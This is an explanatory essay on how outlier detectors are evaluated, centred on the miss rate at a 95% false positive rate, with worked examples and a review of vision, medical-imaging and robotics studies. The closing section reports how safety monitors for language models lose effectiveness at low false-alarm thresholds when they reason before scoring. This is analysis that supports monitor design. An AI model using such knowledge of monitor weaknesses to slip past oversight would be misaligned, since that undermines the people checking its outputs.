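FNR at 95% FPR of Q = 0.95 × Φ(−1.645 − 3) + 0.05 × Φ(−1.645 + 2) = 0.0% + 3.2% = 3.2%

Out of 10,000 outliers, detector P ranks about one among the most normal 5% of inliers, and detector Q ranks about 320 there.

This group has little effect on the AUROC because it is small. It appears in only 5% of the inlier-outlier pairs, so the AUROC falls by at most 0.05 even if every one of those pairs is in the wrong order. Compared with detector P, detector Q loses 0.042 on this group but gains 0.059 from its higher scores for the other outliers.

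The miss rates at other thresholds show where the advantage changes hands:

| Inliers rejected (FPR) | Outliers accepted by P | Outliers accepted by Q |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.1% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 0.013% | 3.2% |

Detector Q misses fewer outliers than detector P until the false positive rate reaches about 35%, after which P misses fewer. Q's miss rate hardly changes between false positive rates of 20% and 80%, because nearly all the outliers it still misses belong to the low-scoring group. Catching even half of that group requires a threshold of −2, which rejects 97.7% of inliers.

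The example shows that allowing more false alarms will catch most of the outliers that detector P misses but very few of those that detector Q misses. Neither the AUROC nor conventional FPR95 reveals this. The example doesn't show that detector P is better, because at a false positive rate of 5%, where many systems might operate, it accepts almost three times as many outliers as detector Q.

Detector Q's 3.2% is also lower than the 5% that a random score gives, even though 64% of its low-scoring outliers pass the strict threshold. The average is low because the other 95% of outliers have high scores. A value below 5% therefore does not show that the detector is safe.

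If the operator knows about the low-scoring group, they can catch most of it while rejecting far fewer inliers than a stricter threshold would. Rejecting inputs that score below −1.645, in addition to those with high scores, would catch 64% of the group and reject another 5% of inliers. To catch the same share by lowering the threshold, the detector would have to reject 99% of inliers. The operator can only reject low scores safely after looking at that end of the range and finding that very low scores are a warning sign.

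### What a stricter threshold buys

The miss rate alone doesn't show how far one can trust the inputs a detector accepts. This also depends on how many inliers it accepts and how common outliers are. If outliers make up a share π of all inputs, the share of outliers among accepted inputs is:

contamination = π × FNR / [π × FNR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)]

In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) use the complement of this quantity, the share of accepted inputs that are inliers, and call it precision.

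Suppose that 1% of inputs are outliers. This is a plausible figure for a factory, since Wheat and colleagues note that defect rates in mass production can easily be below 1%, and a large public dataset from a Bosch production line has 0.6%. A detector accepts 40% of outliers when it rejects 5% of inliers, and 2% of outliers when it rejects 95% of inliers. For 100,000 inputs, the results are:

| Inliers rejected | Inliers accepted | Outliers accepted | Contamination |
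|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94,050 | 400 | 0.42% |
| 95% | 4,950 | 20 | 0.40% |

The stricter threshold reduces the number of missed outliers from 400 to 20, but it also reduces the number of accepted inliers by a factor of 19, so the accepted inputs are hardly any cleaner than before. The operator could have achieved almost the same result by keeping the lenient threshold and using the model on a random nineteenth of the accepted inputs, which would have let through about 21 outliers and 4,950 inliers.

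A simple rule follows from the formula. Let m be the FNR at 95% FPR and F the conventional FPR95, as before. The strict threshold accepts outliers and inliers in proportion to m and 0.05, and the lenient one in proportion to F and 0.95. The strict threshold therefore gives cleaner inputs only if m/0.05 is less than F/0.95, or:

m < F / 19

The share of outliers in the stream doesn't affect this comparison. In the example, m is 2%, only slightly below F/19 at 2.1%, so the strict threshold barely helps. For a random score, F is 95%, so F/19 is 5%, the same as m.

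The rule gives opposite results for detectors P and Q:

| Detector | m | F / 19 | Contamination at 5% FPR | Contamination at 95% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.013% | 1.9% | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| Q | 3.2% | 0.7% | 0.14% | 0.64% |

If 1% of inputs are outliers, as before, a stricter threshold cuts the share of outliers among accepted inputs more than a hundredfold with detector P but raises it more than fourfold with detector Q. An operator worried about outliers who restricted detector Q's system to its most trusted inputs would therefore make each decision riskier. The operator could detect this problem by comparing m with F/19, but not by comparing m with 5%.

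*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves a general version of this result for systems that act only when their confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold never reduces the accuracy of the accepted cases if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the system is more accurate than it is on all the cases above the band taken together. This is because the cases accepted at a low threshold are those that would also pass a higher threshold, plus those in the band between the two. Raising the threshold removes that band, which lowers the average accuracy exactly when the band is more accurate than the cases above it.

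Detector Q has an inversion zone. Among the inputs that score below −1.645, which it rates as most normal, 0.64% are outliers, compared with 0.11% of those that score between −1.645 and 1.645.

Doku also looked for inversions in real data. When a film recommender had little data about some users or films, the number of past ratings was a good guide to when to trust it, and stricter thresholds nearly always improved the results. When tastes changed over time, the same signal led to three violations of the expected pattern, as many as abstaining at random. A large number of ratings can mislead if they reflect old tastes. Signals based on recent activity, or on disagreement between several models, reduced the violations to one or two. Doku recommends checking for inversions on held-out data before relying on a threshold. For an outlier detector, that data would have to include outliers.

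Stricter thresholds work well in some cases. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a small model had an error rate of 7.3% on 1,218 test prompts. The error rate was 2.6% among the most confident 80% of answers, and the most confident 35% (427 answers) contained no errors. The prompts came from the model's own test set, so the result doesn't show how the model would rank outliers.

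### When so strict a threshold would be rational

Whether to reject 95% of inliers is partly a question of cost. Let C_miss be the cost of accepting an outlier and C_alarm the cost of rejecting an inlier. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost of a classifier, which in the terms used here is:

expected cost per input = π × FNR × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_alarm

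Making the threshold slightly stricter moves the detector to the right along its ROC curve. If the curve has a slope of k at that point, each extra percentage point of inliers rejected catches k extra percentage points of outliers. The move is worthwhile as long as the outliers caught save more than the false alarms cost. At the best threshold the two are equal, so:

slope = [(1 − π) / π] × [C_alarm / C_miss]

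In Provost and Fawcett's example, inliers outnumber outliers 5 to 1, and a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve is 5 × 1/25, or 1/5.

For detector P, the slope at threshold t is the ratio of the two normal densities, exp(2t − 2). At the 95% false positive rate, where t = −1.645, this is 0.005. If 1% of inputs are outliers, the threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about 99/0.005, or nearly 20,000, times as bad as a false alarm. If half the inputs are outliers, a miss need only be about 200 times as bad. A threshold this strict therefore makes sense when outliers are common, misses are disastrous or false alarms do almost no harm.

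For detector Q, no ratio of costs makes this threshold the best one. Provost and Fawcett show that a point on the ROC curve can be optimal only if it lies on the upper edge of the curve's convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the curve. Detector Q's low-scoring outliers put a dent in the curve, so the hull follows it only up to a false positive rate of about 25%, then runs straight to the top right corner, where the detector rejects everything. The best threshold therefore rejects either at most about 25% of inliers or all of them. If 1% of inputs are outliers, rejecting everything becomes the best choice once a miss costs more than about 1,250 times as much as a false alarm, and the operator should then switch the system off.

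We can also use the cost formula to choose between the detectors. Suppose again that 1% of inputs are outliers and that each detector uses its own best threshold. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total for 100,000 inputs is equivalent to about 18,000 false alarms with detector Q and 32,000 with detector P. If a miss is as bad as 1,250 false alarms, the total is 99,000 with Q and 75,000 with P. Detector P becomes the better choice when a miss is as bad as about 700 false alarms. The low-scoring group therefore matters most in applications where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, which are usually the ones called safety-critical.

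One can apply the same reasoning to a detector for which only m and F are known. The strict threshold costs less than rejecting everything if:

C_miss / C_alarm < [(1 − π) / π] × 0.05 / m

It costs less than the lenient threshold if:

C_miss / C_alarm > [(1 − π) / π] × 0.90 / (F − m)

Both conditions can hold only if m < F/19, the same rule as for contamination. For the detector that accepts 40% and 2% of outliers, they hold when the ratio is between 234 and 248. At a ratio of 240, the strict threshold saves about 0.15% compared with switching the system off. Even when both conditions hold comfortably, an intermediate threshold may be cheaper still, so the conditions can rule out the strict threshold but cannot show that it is best.

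In practice, nobody knows these costs exactly. Franc and colleagues point out that they are hard to compare because they often have different units, as when minutes of a specialist's time must be weighed against a patient's missed cancer. They also include two costs that the simple formula leaves out. Handling a correctly rejected outlier has a cost, so C_miss should be the extra cost of accepting the outlier rather than rejecting it. The classifier can also misclassify an accepted inlier, so their best rule adds the expected error on the input to the term for outliers. A very uncertain inlier may then be worth rejecting, even though the formula above counts this as a false alarm.

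Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, give false alarms lower priority when warning drivers of danger, because an unnecessary warning may only be an inconvenience while a missed one can be catastrophic. They also note that a system that always warns would be perfectly safe by this standard but useless. A detector that rejects 95% of inliers comes close to always warning, and is worth running only if the 5% it accepts are much safer than those it rejects.

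### Objections

Measuring false negatives at a threshold that rejects 95% of good inputs can help diagnose a detector's weaknesses, even though most systems would never run at that threshold. The outliers that still pass are ones the detector would accept at any normal setting, so their number shows at least how many misses would remain after any tightening the operator could tolerate. The developer can also examine these outliers to see whether they have something in common.

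A few systems come close to this threshold. In the surface-inspection system of *RobustDefect-LLM*, a person reviews 88% of the samples, and the system acts alone on the other 12%. The test samples were all inliers, so this is equivalent to a false positive rate of 88%. Both of the classifier's errors were among the reviewed samples, so it made none on the 33 left to the system. But without outliers, the test doesn't show how many the system would wrongly trust. The FNR at an 88% false positive rate would measure this, so it would be one of the most useful numbers to report for this system.

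Farid and colleagues go slightly further, permitting a false positive rate of up to 90% in one version of their drone detector to keep the false negative rate below 10%. They describe this setting as suitable for safety-critical uses. The actual rates were lower than these limits. The detector also evaluates a batch of flights together and can return "unknown", unlike one that has to accept or reject every image.

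A value of zero doesn't show that a detector catches outliers at ordinary thresholds. Suppose inlier scores follow N(0, 1) and outlier scores cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Almost no outliers score below −1.645, so the FNR at 95% FPR is practically zero. But almost none score above 1.645 either, so conventional FPR95 is practically 100%. The AUROC is 50%, and the detector is useless at a normal threshold. Anyone who reports the FNR at 95% FPR should therefore report conventional FPR95 as well, which also lets readers compare m with F/19.

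Even a detector that scores perfectly on both metrics doesn't make the whole system safe. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulates a detector that rejects every outlier and accepts every inlier, for two networks and 27 sets of outliers. In most cases, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on inliers. Accepting an outlier also isn't always harmful, since the network sometimes handles it correctly.

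Another objection is that research on rare but important errors generally looks at the opposite end of the ROC curve. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that average metrics often hide how a classifier behaves at the thresholds that matter, usually those with very few false positives. One of its examples is from privacy research, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in a training set. An attack can look strong on average but identify nobody at a realistic threshold, so researchers now measure how many people it identifies at a false positive rate below 0.1%.

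Like the privacy measure, which tests the attacker's most confident claims that someone was in the training set, the FNR at 95% FPR tests the detector's most confident claims that an input is normal. Its false positive rate is high only because outliers are the positive class. If inliers were the positive class, the same strict threshold would have a true positive rate of 5%. The objection is still partly valid, because an operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms also needs to know how the detector performs at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

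The 95% false positive rate is a convention, and 90% or 99% would serve the same purpose. Detector Q accepts 3.8% of outliers at 90% and 1.9% at 99%, while detector P accepts 0.05% and 0.0008%, so P still accepts far fewer. However, Q does better than a random score only at 90% and 95%. At 99% it does worse, because a random score accepts 1% of outliers. A developer with enough data can avoid depending on one rate by plotting the right-hand end of the ROC curve.

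## Benchmarks and application studies: how many ordinary outliers get through

Papers report the conventional FPR95 (F) and AUROC (A), which together imply that the FNR at 95% FPR (m) is at most (1 − A − 0.05F) / 0.90. This bound gives a rough idea of how many ordinary outliers, such as photographs or scans that nobody has altered to mislead a network, are among the inputs a detector scores as most normal.

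### The custom of accepting 95% of inliers

When Liang and colleagues presented ODIN in 2017, the result they chose for their abstract was a fall in conventional FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Papers from 2025 still compare detectors at this operating point. ODIN processes an image in three steps:

1. It finds the class with the largest probability and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises this probability.
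2. It runs the shifted image through the network and divides the logits by a temperature, such as 1,000, before the softmax.
3. It compares the new largest probability with the threshold.

The shift tends to raise the probability more for inliers than for outliers, which widens the gap between them.

Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the shift separately for each set of outliers. They held out 1,000 of the outliers, tried 210 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest FPR95. The published results therefore describe a detector tuned on a sample from the same set of outliers used in the test, at the same threshold. A deployed detector has no such sample, although they found that the choice of outliers for tuning made little difference.

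The main results for ODIN cover 20 tests, which combine two networks, two sets of inliers and five sets of natural images as outliers. The published figures imply that m is below 5%, the value for a random score, in nine tests for ODIN and seven for the maximum softmax score. In each score's remaining tests, m could be above or below 5%. With DenseNet and CIFAR-10, ODIN's m is at most 1.5% for all five sets of outliers. With Wide ResNet and CIFAR-100, the upper limit on ODIN's m ranges from 6.7% to 14.7% across the five sets.

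An improvement at the lenient threshold doesn't always extend to stricter ones. Liang and colleagues report that with Wide ResNet and CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced F for shrunken ImageNet pictures from 45.6% to 25.5%, but the AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. Average precision, the share of inliers among accepted inputs averaged over thresholds, fell from 89.7% to 89.0%. Precision must have risen at the lenient threshold, where ODIN accepted fewer outliers, so it must have fallen at some stricter thresholds, where ODIN let through more outliers than the plain softmax score did. The same happened with another set, iSUN. The figures don't show whether the 95% false positive rate was among the thresholds where ODIN did worse.

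### Near and far outliers

The OpenOOD benchmark separates near outliers from far ones. When the inliers are from CIFAR-10, the near outliers are from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain similar kinds of photographs. The far outliers are images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places.

*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 detectors on this benchmark with a new one that targets confidently labelled outliers. When a classifier labels a picture "cat", it might usually rank "dog" second and "lorry" last. An outlier can get a high probability for "cat" without the other classes following in the usual order. The researchers worked out the typical order for each class and trained a network to reproduce it. The detector scores an image by how far its logits depart from the pattern for its label.

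The detector ranked second for near outliers and third for far ones, averaged over the benchmark's sets of inliers. Among methods that train on a separate collection of outliers, only Outlier Exposure did better overall. On Tiny ImageNet's near outliers, Denipitiyage and colleagues report an FPR95 4.3% lower than the best competitor's. They describe FPR95 in the conventional way, but OpenOOD treats outliers as positive, so if they used the benchmark's own code, their figures would be shares of inliers rejected. Under either definition, a lower FPR95 could come entirely from catching borderline outliers, so it doesn't show whether fewer outliers get a score typical of the most normal inliers, which is what the method is meant to achieve.

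The best detector also depends on the network and on how far the outliers are from the inliers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, grouped outliers into near, middle and far by their distance from the inliers in CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space. Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding the classifier's errors on inliers. For stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the network's features did better on convolutional networks, while two other methods stayed competitive on a vision transformer.

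One of their two main metrics, the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), puts more weight on the most confident errors than the AUROC does. It averages the error rate among accepted inputs over every share of inputs the detector could accept. An error counts at every threshold that accepts it, and it counts most when few other inputs are accepted. If a share q of all inputs rank as more normal than the error, its contribution is proportional to −ln(q), so an error at q = 0.01 counts 6.6 times as much as one at q = 0.5. Their other main metric, AUGRC, averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. An error's contribution is then proportional to 1 − q, so an error at q = 0.01 counts only about twice as much as one at q = 0.5. The AUROC weights outliers similarly, since an outlier that ranks as more normal than every inlier lowers the AUROC twice as much as one that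 ranks in the middle of the inliers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also discuss why the maximum softmax score performs poorly with many classes. If several classes look alike, the network may split most of the probability among them, so even an ordinary inlier gets a low maximum probability. This raises F because the threshold must be low enough to accept these inliers. It has less effect on m, whose threshold depends only on the most confident 5% of inliers. A high FPR95 on CIFAR-100 therefore partly reflects hard inliers rather than outliers that look very normal.

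The outliers' distance from the inliers does not always predict how hard they are to detect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the inliers to compare ODIN with SNGP, a network designed so that distances between its features reflect distances between images. The last column gives the range of m consistent with their results.

| Detector | Outliers | AUROC | Conventional FPR95 | Possible m |
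|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny ImageNet (near) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0–0.8% |
| ODIN | House numbers (far) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 0–8.4% |
| SNGP | Tiny ImageNet (near) | 97.4% | 14.1% | 0–2.1% |
| SNGP | House numbers (far) | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0–0.8% |

House numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles, but ODIN accepted half of them at the usual threshold. Its false negative rate at 95% false positive rate, m, could be zero on this set, which would mean that all its misses were fairly ordinary, or as high as 8.4%, well above the 5% expected from a random score. ODIN's miss rate of 17.0% at a false positive rate of 19.6% lowers the highest possible m to 6.7%. That range still includes 5%, so even with three figures from the same test, we can't tell whether ODIN does better or worse than chance at 95% false positive rate.

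Outliers can also be hard to detect when each observation is normal and only the sequence is wrong. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a trained network lands a simulated spacecraft. A fault begins a third of the way through each flight, and eight detectors score every time step. For noise in the sensors, the best detector had an AUROC of 99.9%, so m was at most 0.1%. For a delay in the sensor readings, the best AUROC was 69.7%, so m could be as high as 32%. Each delayed reading is a real one from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself. The hardest fault changed the craft's motion only while the main engine fired. The best AUROC for that fault was 63.6%, so m could be as high as 38%.

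If a detector accepts these steps, the network continues to steer a craft that no longer responds as it did in training. The benchmark sets most detectors' thresholds at a high percentile of their scores on flights without faults. The detector with the best average AUROC uses its highest score on those flights instead, which should give very few false alarms.

The benchmark also shows that a detector can appear to detect faults when it is mostly tracking elapsed time. One score tended to change over the course of a flight even without a fault, so it separated late steps from early ones. In a comparison limited to faulty and normal steps from the same moment, its average AUROC was 53.9%, close to chance.

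### Scores and usable thresholds

The AUROC, conventional FPR95 and the FNR at 95% FPR do not measure the size of the gap between inlier and outlier scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that this hides an important difference between detectors. They simulated two detectors that separate inliers from outliers perfectly, so both have an AUROC of 100%. One leaves a wide gap, and an operator could put the threshold almost anywhere inside it. The other leaves almost no gap, so a slightly different threshold would cause many errors.

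Their alternative is the *area under the threshold curve* (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false positive rate and the false negative rate against the threshold, and average the two areas:

AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the FNR curve) / 2

The area under the FPR curve equals the average inlier score. The area under the FNR curve equals 1 minus the average outlier score. The formula therefore simplifies to:

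AUTC = [1 − (average outlier score − average inlier score)] / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that scores every inlier 0 and every outlier 1 has an AUTC of 0%, and one that assigns scores at random has 50%. The two perfect detectors in the simulation have AUTCs of 5.2% and 42.7%.

Because the AUTC depends only on the two averages, a small group of very low-scoring outliers has little effect on it. Suppose detector R spreads its inlier scores evenly between 0.40 and 0.50 and gives every outlier 0.55. Detector S spreads its inlier scores evenly between 0.10 and 0.30, gives 97% of outliers a score of 1, and gives the other 3% a score of 0.

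| Detector | Average inlier score | Average outlier score | AUTC | FNR at 95% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.45 | 0.55 | 45.0% | 0% |
| S | 0.20 | 0.97 | 11.5% | 3% |

The AUTC correctly reflects detector R's fragility. If a new camera raised all the inlier scores by 0.10, a threshold of 0.52 would reject 80% of the inliers instead of none. The FNR at 95% FPR doesn't capture this fragility, but it does capture detector S's low-scoring outliers, which pass any threshold that accepts even a single inlier.

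The two real detectors show a similar conflict. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%), mainly because its inlier scores average 0.03 while ODIN's average 0.45. But SNGP misses more than three times as many outliers when both detectors reject 5% of inliers.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the AUTC weights both kinds of error equally, changes if someone rescales the scores, and rewards scores close to 0 and 1 even when moderate scores would better reflect the true probability that an input is an outlier. They recommend reporting the two areas separately, along with both error rates at a fixed threshold.

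They use the label "FNR95" for the 80% miss rate of one of their simulated detectors at the usual threshold. This can't be the FNR at 95% FPR (m), because the detector's AUROC of 84.7% means m is at most 16%. Readers can use the limits on m to check other unfamiliar labels.

### Outliers and mistakes

A measure that counts outliers leaves out the mistakes a network makes on inliers, so a detector can be perfect by that measure and still miss some of the network's mistakes. The perfect detector simulated in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* missed some in tests with altered images and also in the 18 tests that used new classes as outliers, where it caught a median of less than 93% of the mistakes.

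The share of a network's mistakes that a perfect outlier detector catches depends on the network's error rate on inliers. If a test has as many outliers as inliers, and the network mislabels every outlier and a share e of the inliers, the detector catches 1 / (1 + e) of the mistakes. The DenseNets that Liang and colleagues trained had error rates of 4.81% on CIFAR-10 and 22.37% on CIFAR-100, so the detector would catch 95% and 82% of their mistakes, respectively.

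In practice, outliers may be much rarer than in a benchmark. If they make up 1% of inputs and the network has the CIFAR-10 error rate, a perfect detector, with an FNR at 95% FPR of zero, catches only 17% of the network's mistakes, because the other 83% are on inliers.

Which detector looks best can also depend on whether a study counts outliers or the network's mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* compares six detectors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, accepts an input if the network's internal features fall inside boxes drawn around the features of the training data. It caught a clearly larger share of the network's mistakes than the other detectors did, but it had no such clear lead at catching outliers.

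The boxes also show how a detector can end up accepting the wrong inputs. One network in the experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. The features of such images often lie far from those of the rest of their class, so including them makes the boxes much larger. Leaving them out raised the average share of mistakes caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

One can adapt the FNR at 95% FPR to this objection by making wrong outputs the positive class. It then measures the share of wrong outputs the detector accepts when it rejects 95% of correct ones. This includes confident mistakes on inliers and leaves out outliers that the network handles correctly. Calculating it requires knowing the right answer for every test input, not just where the input came from.

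### Scans from other patients and other machines

In medical imaging, some outliers that a detector misses are harmless and others ruin the result. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested detectors on two networks that outline abnormalities in 3D scans. One outlines nodules in lung CT scans, and the other outlines vestibular schwannoma, a tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance, in brain MRI scans.

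For the lung network, the outliers were head scans, abdominal scans, chest scans of patients with COVID-19, and chest scans from other machines. Accepting any of these would mean accepting poor outlines. The overlap between the network's outlines and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.50 on ordinary scans but 0.18 on scans from other machines. On COVID-19 scans the overlap was 0.00, and the network marked an average of 13 false nodules per scan, compared with 5 on ordinary scans.

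Vasiliuk and colleagues chose to accept 95% of inliers because outliers are rare in practice and a useful detector must let most ordinary scans through. The table shows some of their results:

| Outliers | Detector | AUROC | Conventional FPR95 | Possible m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | SVD | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Abdominal CT | SVD | 0.97 | 13% | 0–2.6% |
| COVID-19 chest CT | MOOD-1 | 0.66 | 51% | 0–35% |
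| COVID-19 chest CT | IHF-NN | 0.88 | 54% | 0–10% |
| Chest CT, other machines | MOOD-1 | 0.51 | 73% | 0–50% |
| Chest CT, other machines | IHF-NN | 0.73 | 88% | 0–25% |

SVD compares the network's internal features for a scan with those for the nearest training scan. MOOD-1 is a separate network trained to find patches pasted into normal scans. IHF-NN, the paper's own method, does not use the network and instead compares histograms of scan brightness. SVD flagged most scans of the wrong part of the body, but each of the other eight detectors accepted more than half of the abdominal scans at the usual threshold. Each of the nine accepted at least 73% of the chest scans from other machines.

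MOOD-1 has the lowest FPR95 for both kinds of chest scan, so it would be the best choice at the usual operating point. But IHF-NN has a higher AUROC and a lower upper limit on m, so it may be better at the strict end, although the ranges overlap and the order could be reversed.

IHF-NN does better than SVD in the paper's main averages, with an FPR95 of about 25% against 31%, but those averages include scans with artificial distortions. On the seven sets of unaltered scans alone, SVD does better, averaging 25% against 28% for IHF-NN.

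#### A case where most outliers look more normal than inliers

The brain network is a rare case where published figures set a high lower limit on m. One set of outliers was scans from patients with glioblastoma, a different kind of brain tumour. The detector used the entropy of the network's predictions, which is low when the network is confident. Its conventional FPR95 was 86% and its AUROC was 0.14, far worse than a random score.

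When the AUROC is this low, it also limits m from below. The FNR is at most 1 for false positive rates up to 5%, at most F between 5% and 95%, and at most m beyond that. Adding the areas gives:

1 − A ≤ 0.05 + 0.90F + 0.05m

Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, m must be at least 53%.

The way the detector handles empty outlines probably explains this. It averages the entropy over the area that the network marks as tumour, and if the network marks nothing, Vasiliuk and colleagues set the score to 0, the lowest possible value. The network's average overlap on the glioblastoma scans was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.34, which is about what one would expect if 86% of the scans had an overlap of 1 for a correct empty outline and the rest had an overlap of 0. Those 86% would all have an outlier score of 0, below every inlier with a marked tumour. That would make m about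 86% and produce the reported FPR95 and AUROC.

An operator can't catch these scans by lowering the threshold. Vasiliuk and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, which rejects a scan if the marked volume is unusually small or large. It missed only 1% of the glioblastoma scans.

However, the network may have been right about most of the outliers that the entropy detector missed. Its task was to find schwannomas, and an empty outline is the correct answer for a scan that has none. Vasiliuk and colleagues raise this point about scans of healthy people, where rejecting a correct empty outline arguably makes the detector worse. The FNR at 95% FPR correctly shows that this detector ranks the scans the wrong way round, but not whether anyone would come to harm. That depends on whether a doctor reads an empty outline as "no schwannoma" or as "no tumour".

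### Distances during eye surgery

*Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that guides an injection needle towards the retina. A probe in the needle takes depth scans, and a network uses them to estimate the distance to the retina's surface. If a detector accepts a corrupted scan, the network may estimate the wrong distance and the needle could injure the eye within moments.

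In a test with 2,000 scans from pigs' eyes, Jungo and colleagues corrupted a known share of the scans and rejected the same share, starting with the highest outlier scores, rather than fixing the false positive rate. Every miss therefore comes with one false alarm. If 1,800 scans are corrupt and the detector misses 20 of them, it must also reject 20 of the 200 good scans, for a false negative rate of 1.1% and a false positive rate of 10%. During an operation, nobody would know the share of corrupted scans, so this method can be used to compare detectors but not to set a working threshold.

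The best detector measured how far a scan's features lay from those of 334 good scans. With this detector, the distance network's average error stayed almost constant, even when 90% of the scans were corrupted. Rejecting the scans on which the network was most uncertain gave worse results than rejecting none, because it removed many good scans and kept corrupted ones.

The study also tested the detectors on 258 scans with real defects and 258 good ones. The feature-based detector again did best, though it missed some bad scans with structures resembling a retina. Two other detectors seemed to give higher outlier scores to good scans than to bad ones. Calculating the FNR at 95% FPR for any of these detectors would only require counting the bad scans that scored below about the 13th lowest good scan.

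Strict thresholds are more realistic here than in most applications, because a false alarm can do very little harm. The probe makes about 700 depth measurements per second, and each scan combines ten, so a new scan arrives about 70 times per second. One unnecessary rejection delays the next estimate by about 14 milliseconds. If false alarms occurred at random, a detector that rejected 95% of good scans would still accept three or four per second. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the needle moves. In practice, the detector might reject every good scan from the same part of the eye, leaving the robot without a measurement for much longer.

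### Failed liver outlines at 73 sites

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, looked for failures rather than outliers. They evaluated a network that outlines the liver in CT scans and was already in use at a cancer centre. Doctors use such outlines to estimate liver volume, plan surgery and check whether treatment has destroyed enough tissue around a tumour. The test scans came from 400 patients in the centre's internal database and 100 in its external one, covering 73 sites in total.

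Three readers graded the outlines, and a majority vote decided which had failed. An outline failed if at least 10% of the liver's slices needed editing. The most common failure was leaving out part of an enlarged left lobe. If the detector accepted such an outline, the estimated liver volume would be too small.

Each detector's threshold was chosen on another 400 patients to maximize Youden's J, the share of failures caught minus the share of good outlines rejected. This weights the two error rates equally, so a missed failure counts more than a false alarm when failures are rarer than good outlines. In this group, where 13% of the outlines were failures, one missed failure counts as much as about 7 false alarms. In the internal test, where 3% were failures, it would count as much as about 30.

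| Detector | Good outlines rejected (internal) | Failures caught (internal) | Good outlines rejected (external) | Failures caught (external) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax score | 20% | 7 of 13 | 48% | 2 of 5 |
| Energy score | 15% | 4 of 13 | 40% | 0 of 5 |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 12% | 13 of 13 | 23% | 5 of 5 |

The energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, rejected 40% of the good external outlines without catching any failures. Its AUROC on the external outlines was 0.37, so even a threshold that rejected 95% of the good ones could miss up to two of the five failures.

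Pairwise Surface DSC, the method the paper proposes, did much better. Five versions of the network outline the same liver, and the detector measures how much of their surfaces agree to within 2 millimetres. It caught all 18 failures while rejecting fewer than a quarter of good outlines, so no failure in the test was among the 5% it scored as most reliable. Eighteen failures are too few to conclude that such cases never occur.

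For all three detectors, the same threshold rejected many more good outlines in the external test than in the internal one. A threshold that rejects 95% of good inputs at one hospital may therefore reject a different share at another. Comparing FNR at 95% FPR between hospitals requires a separate threshold for each.

### Monitors with very few false alarms

Monitors of language models usually operate at low false positive rates, the opposite end of the ROC curve. *Reasoning's Razor* studies models that check text for unsafe content or for claims that a source doesn't support. The positive class is unsafe or unsupported text, and the score is the probability the monitor assigns to that class.

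A false alarm from such a monitor can block an ordinary user's request or make the system regenerate its answer. If a service receives a million safe requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% flags 10,000 of them, and a rate of 95% flags 950,000. The paper therefore measures how much unsafe text a monitor catches when it flags at most 1% of safe text. That limit is at the left-hand end of the ROC curve, where the monitor flags only the text it scores as most suspicious, whereas the FNR at 95% FPR comes from the right-hand end.

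A monitor can do badly at one end and well at the other. *Reasoning's Razor* tests a model that writes out its reasoning before it decides whether text is safe. On one set of responses, XSTest, it gave these results:

| Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses caught | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 17.9% | 97.4% | 2.6% |

The monitor is useless at a false positive rate of 1%. But its miss rate can only fall as it flags more responses, so at a false positive rate of 95% it misses at most 2.6%, compared with 5% for a random score. On another set, SafeRLHF, the monitor missed 47.3% of unsafe responses when it flagged 23.8% of safe ones, so its miss rate at a false positive rate of 95% could be anywhere from 0 to 47.3%.

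Averaged over the safety tests, the monitor caught 40.0% of unsafe text at a false positive rate of 1% when it answered directly, but only 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the monitor was wrong. In one example, the monitor's estimated probability that a safe request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Confident false alarms like this score higher than much of the unsafe text, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also lets that text through.

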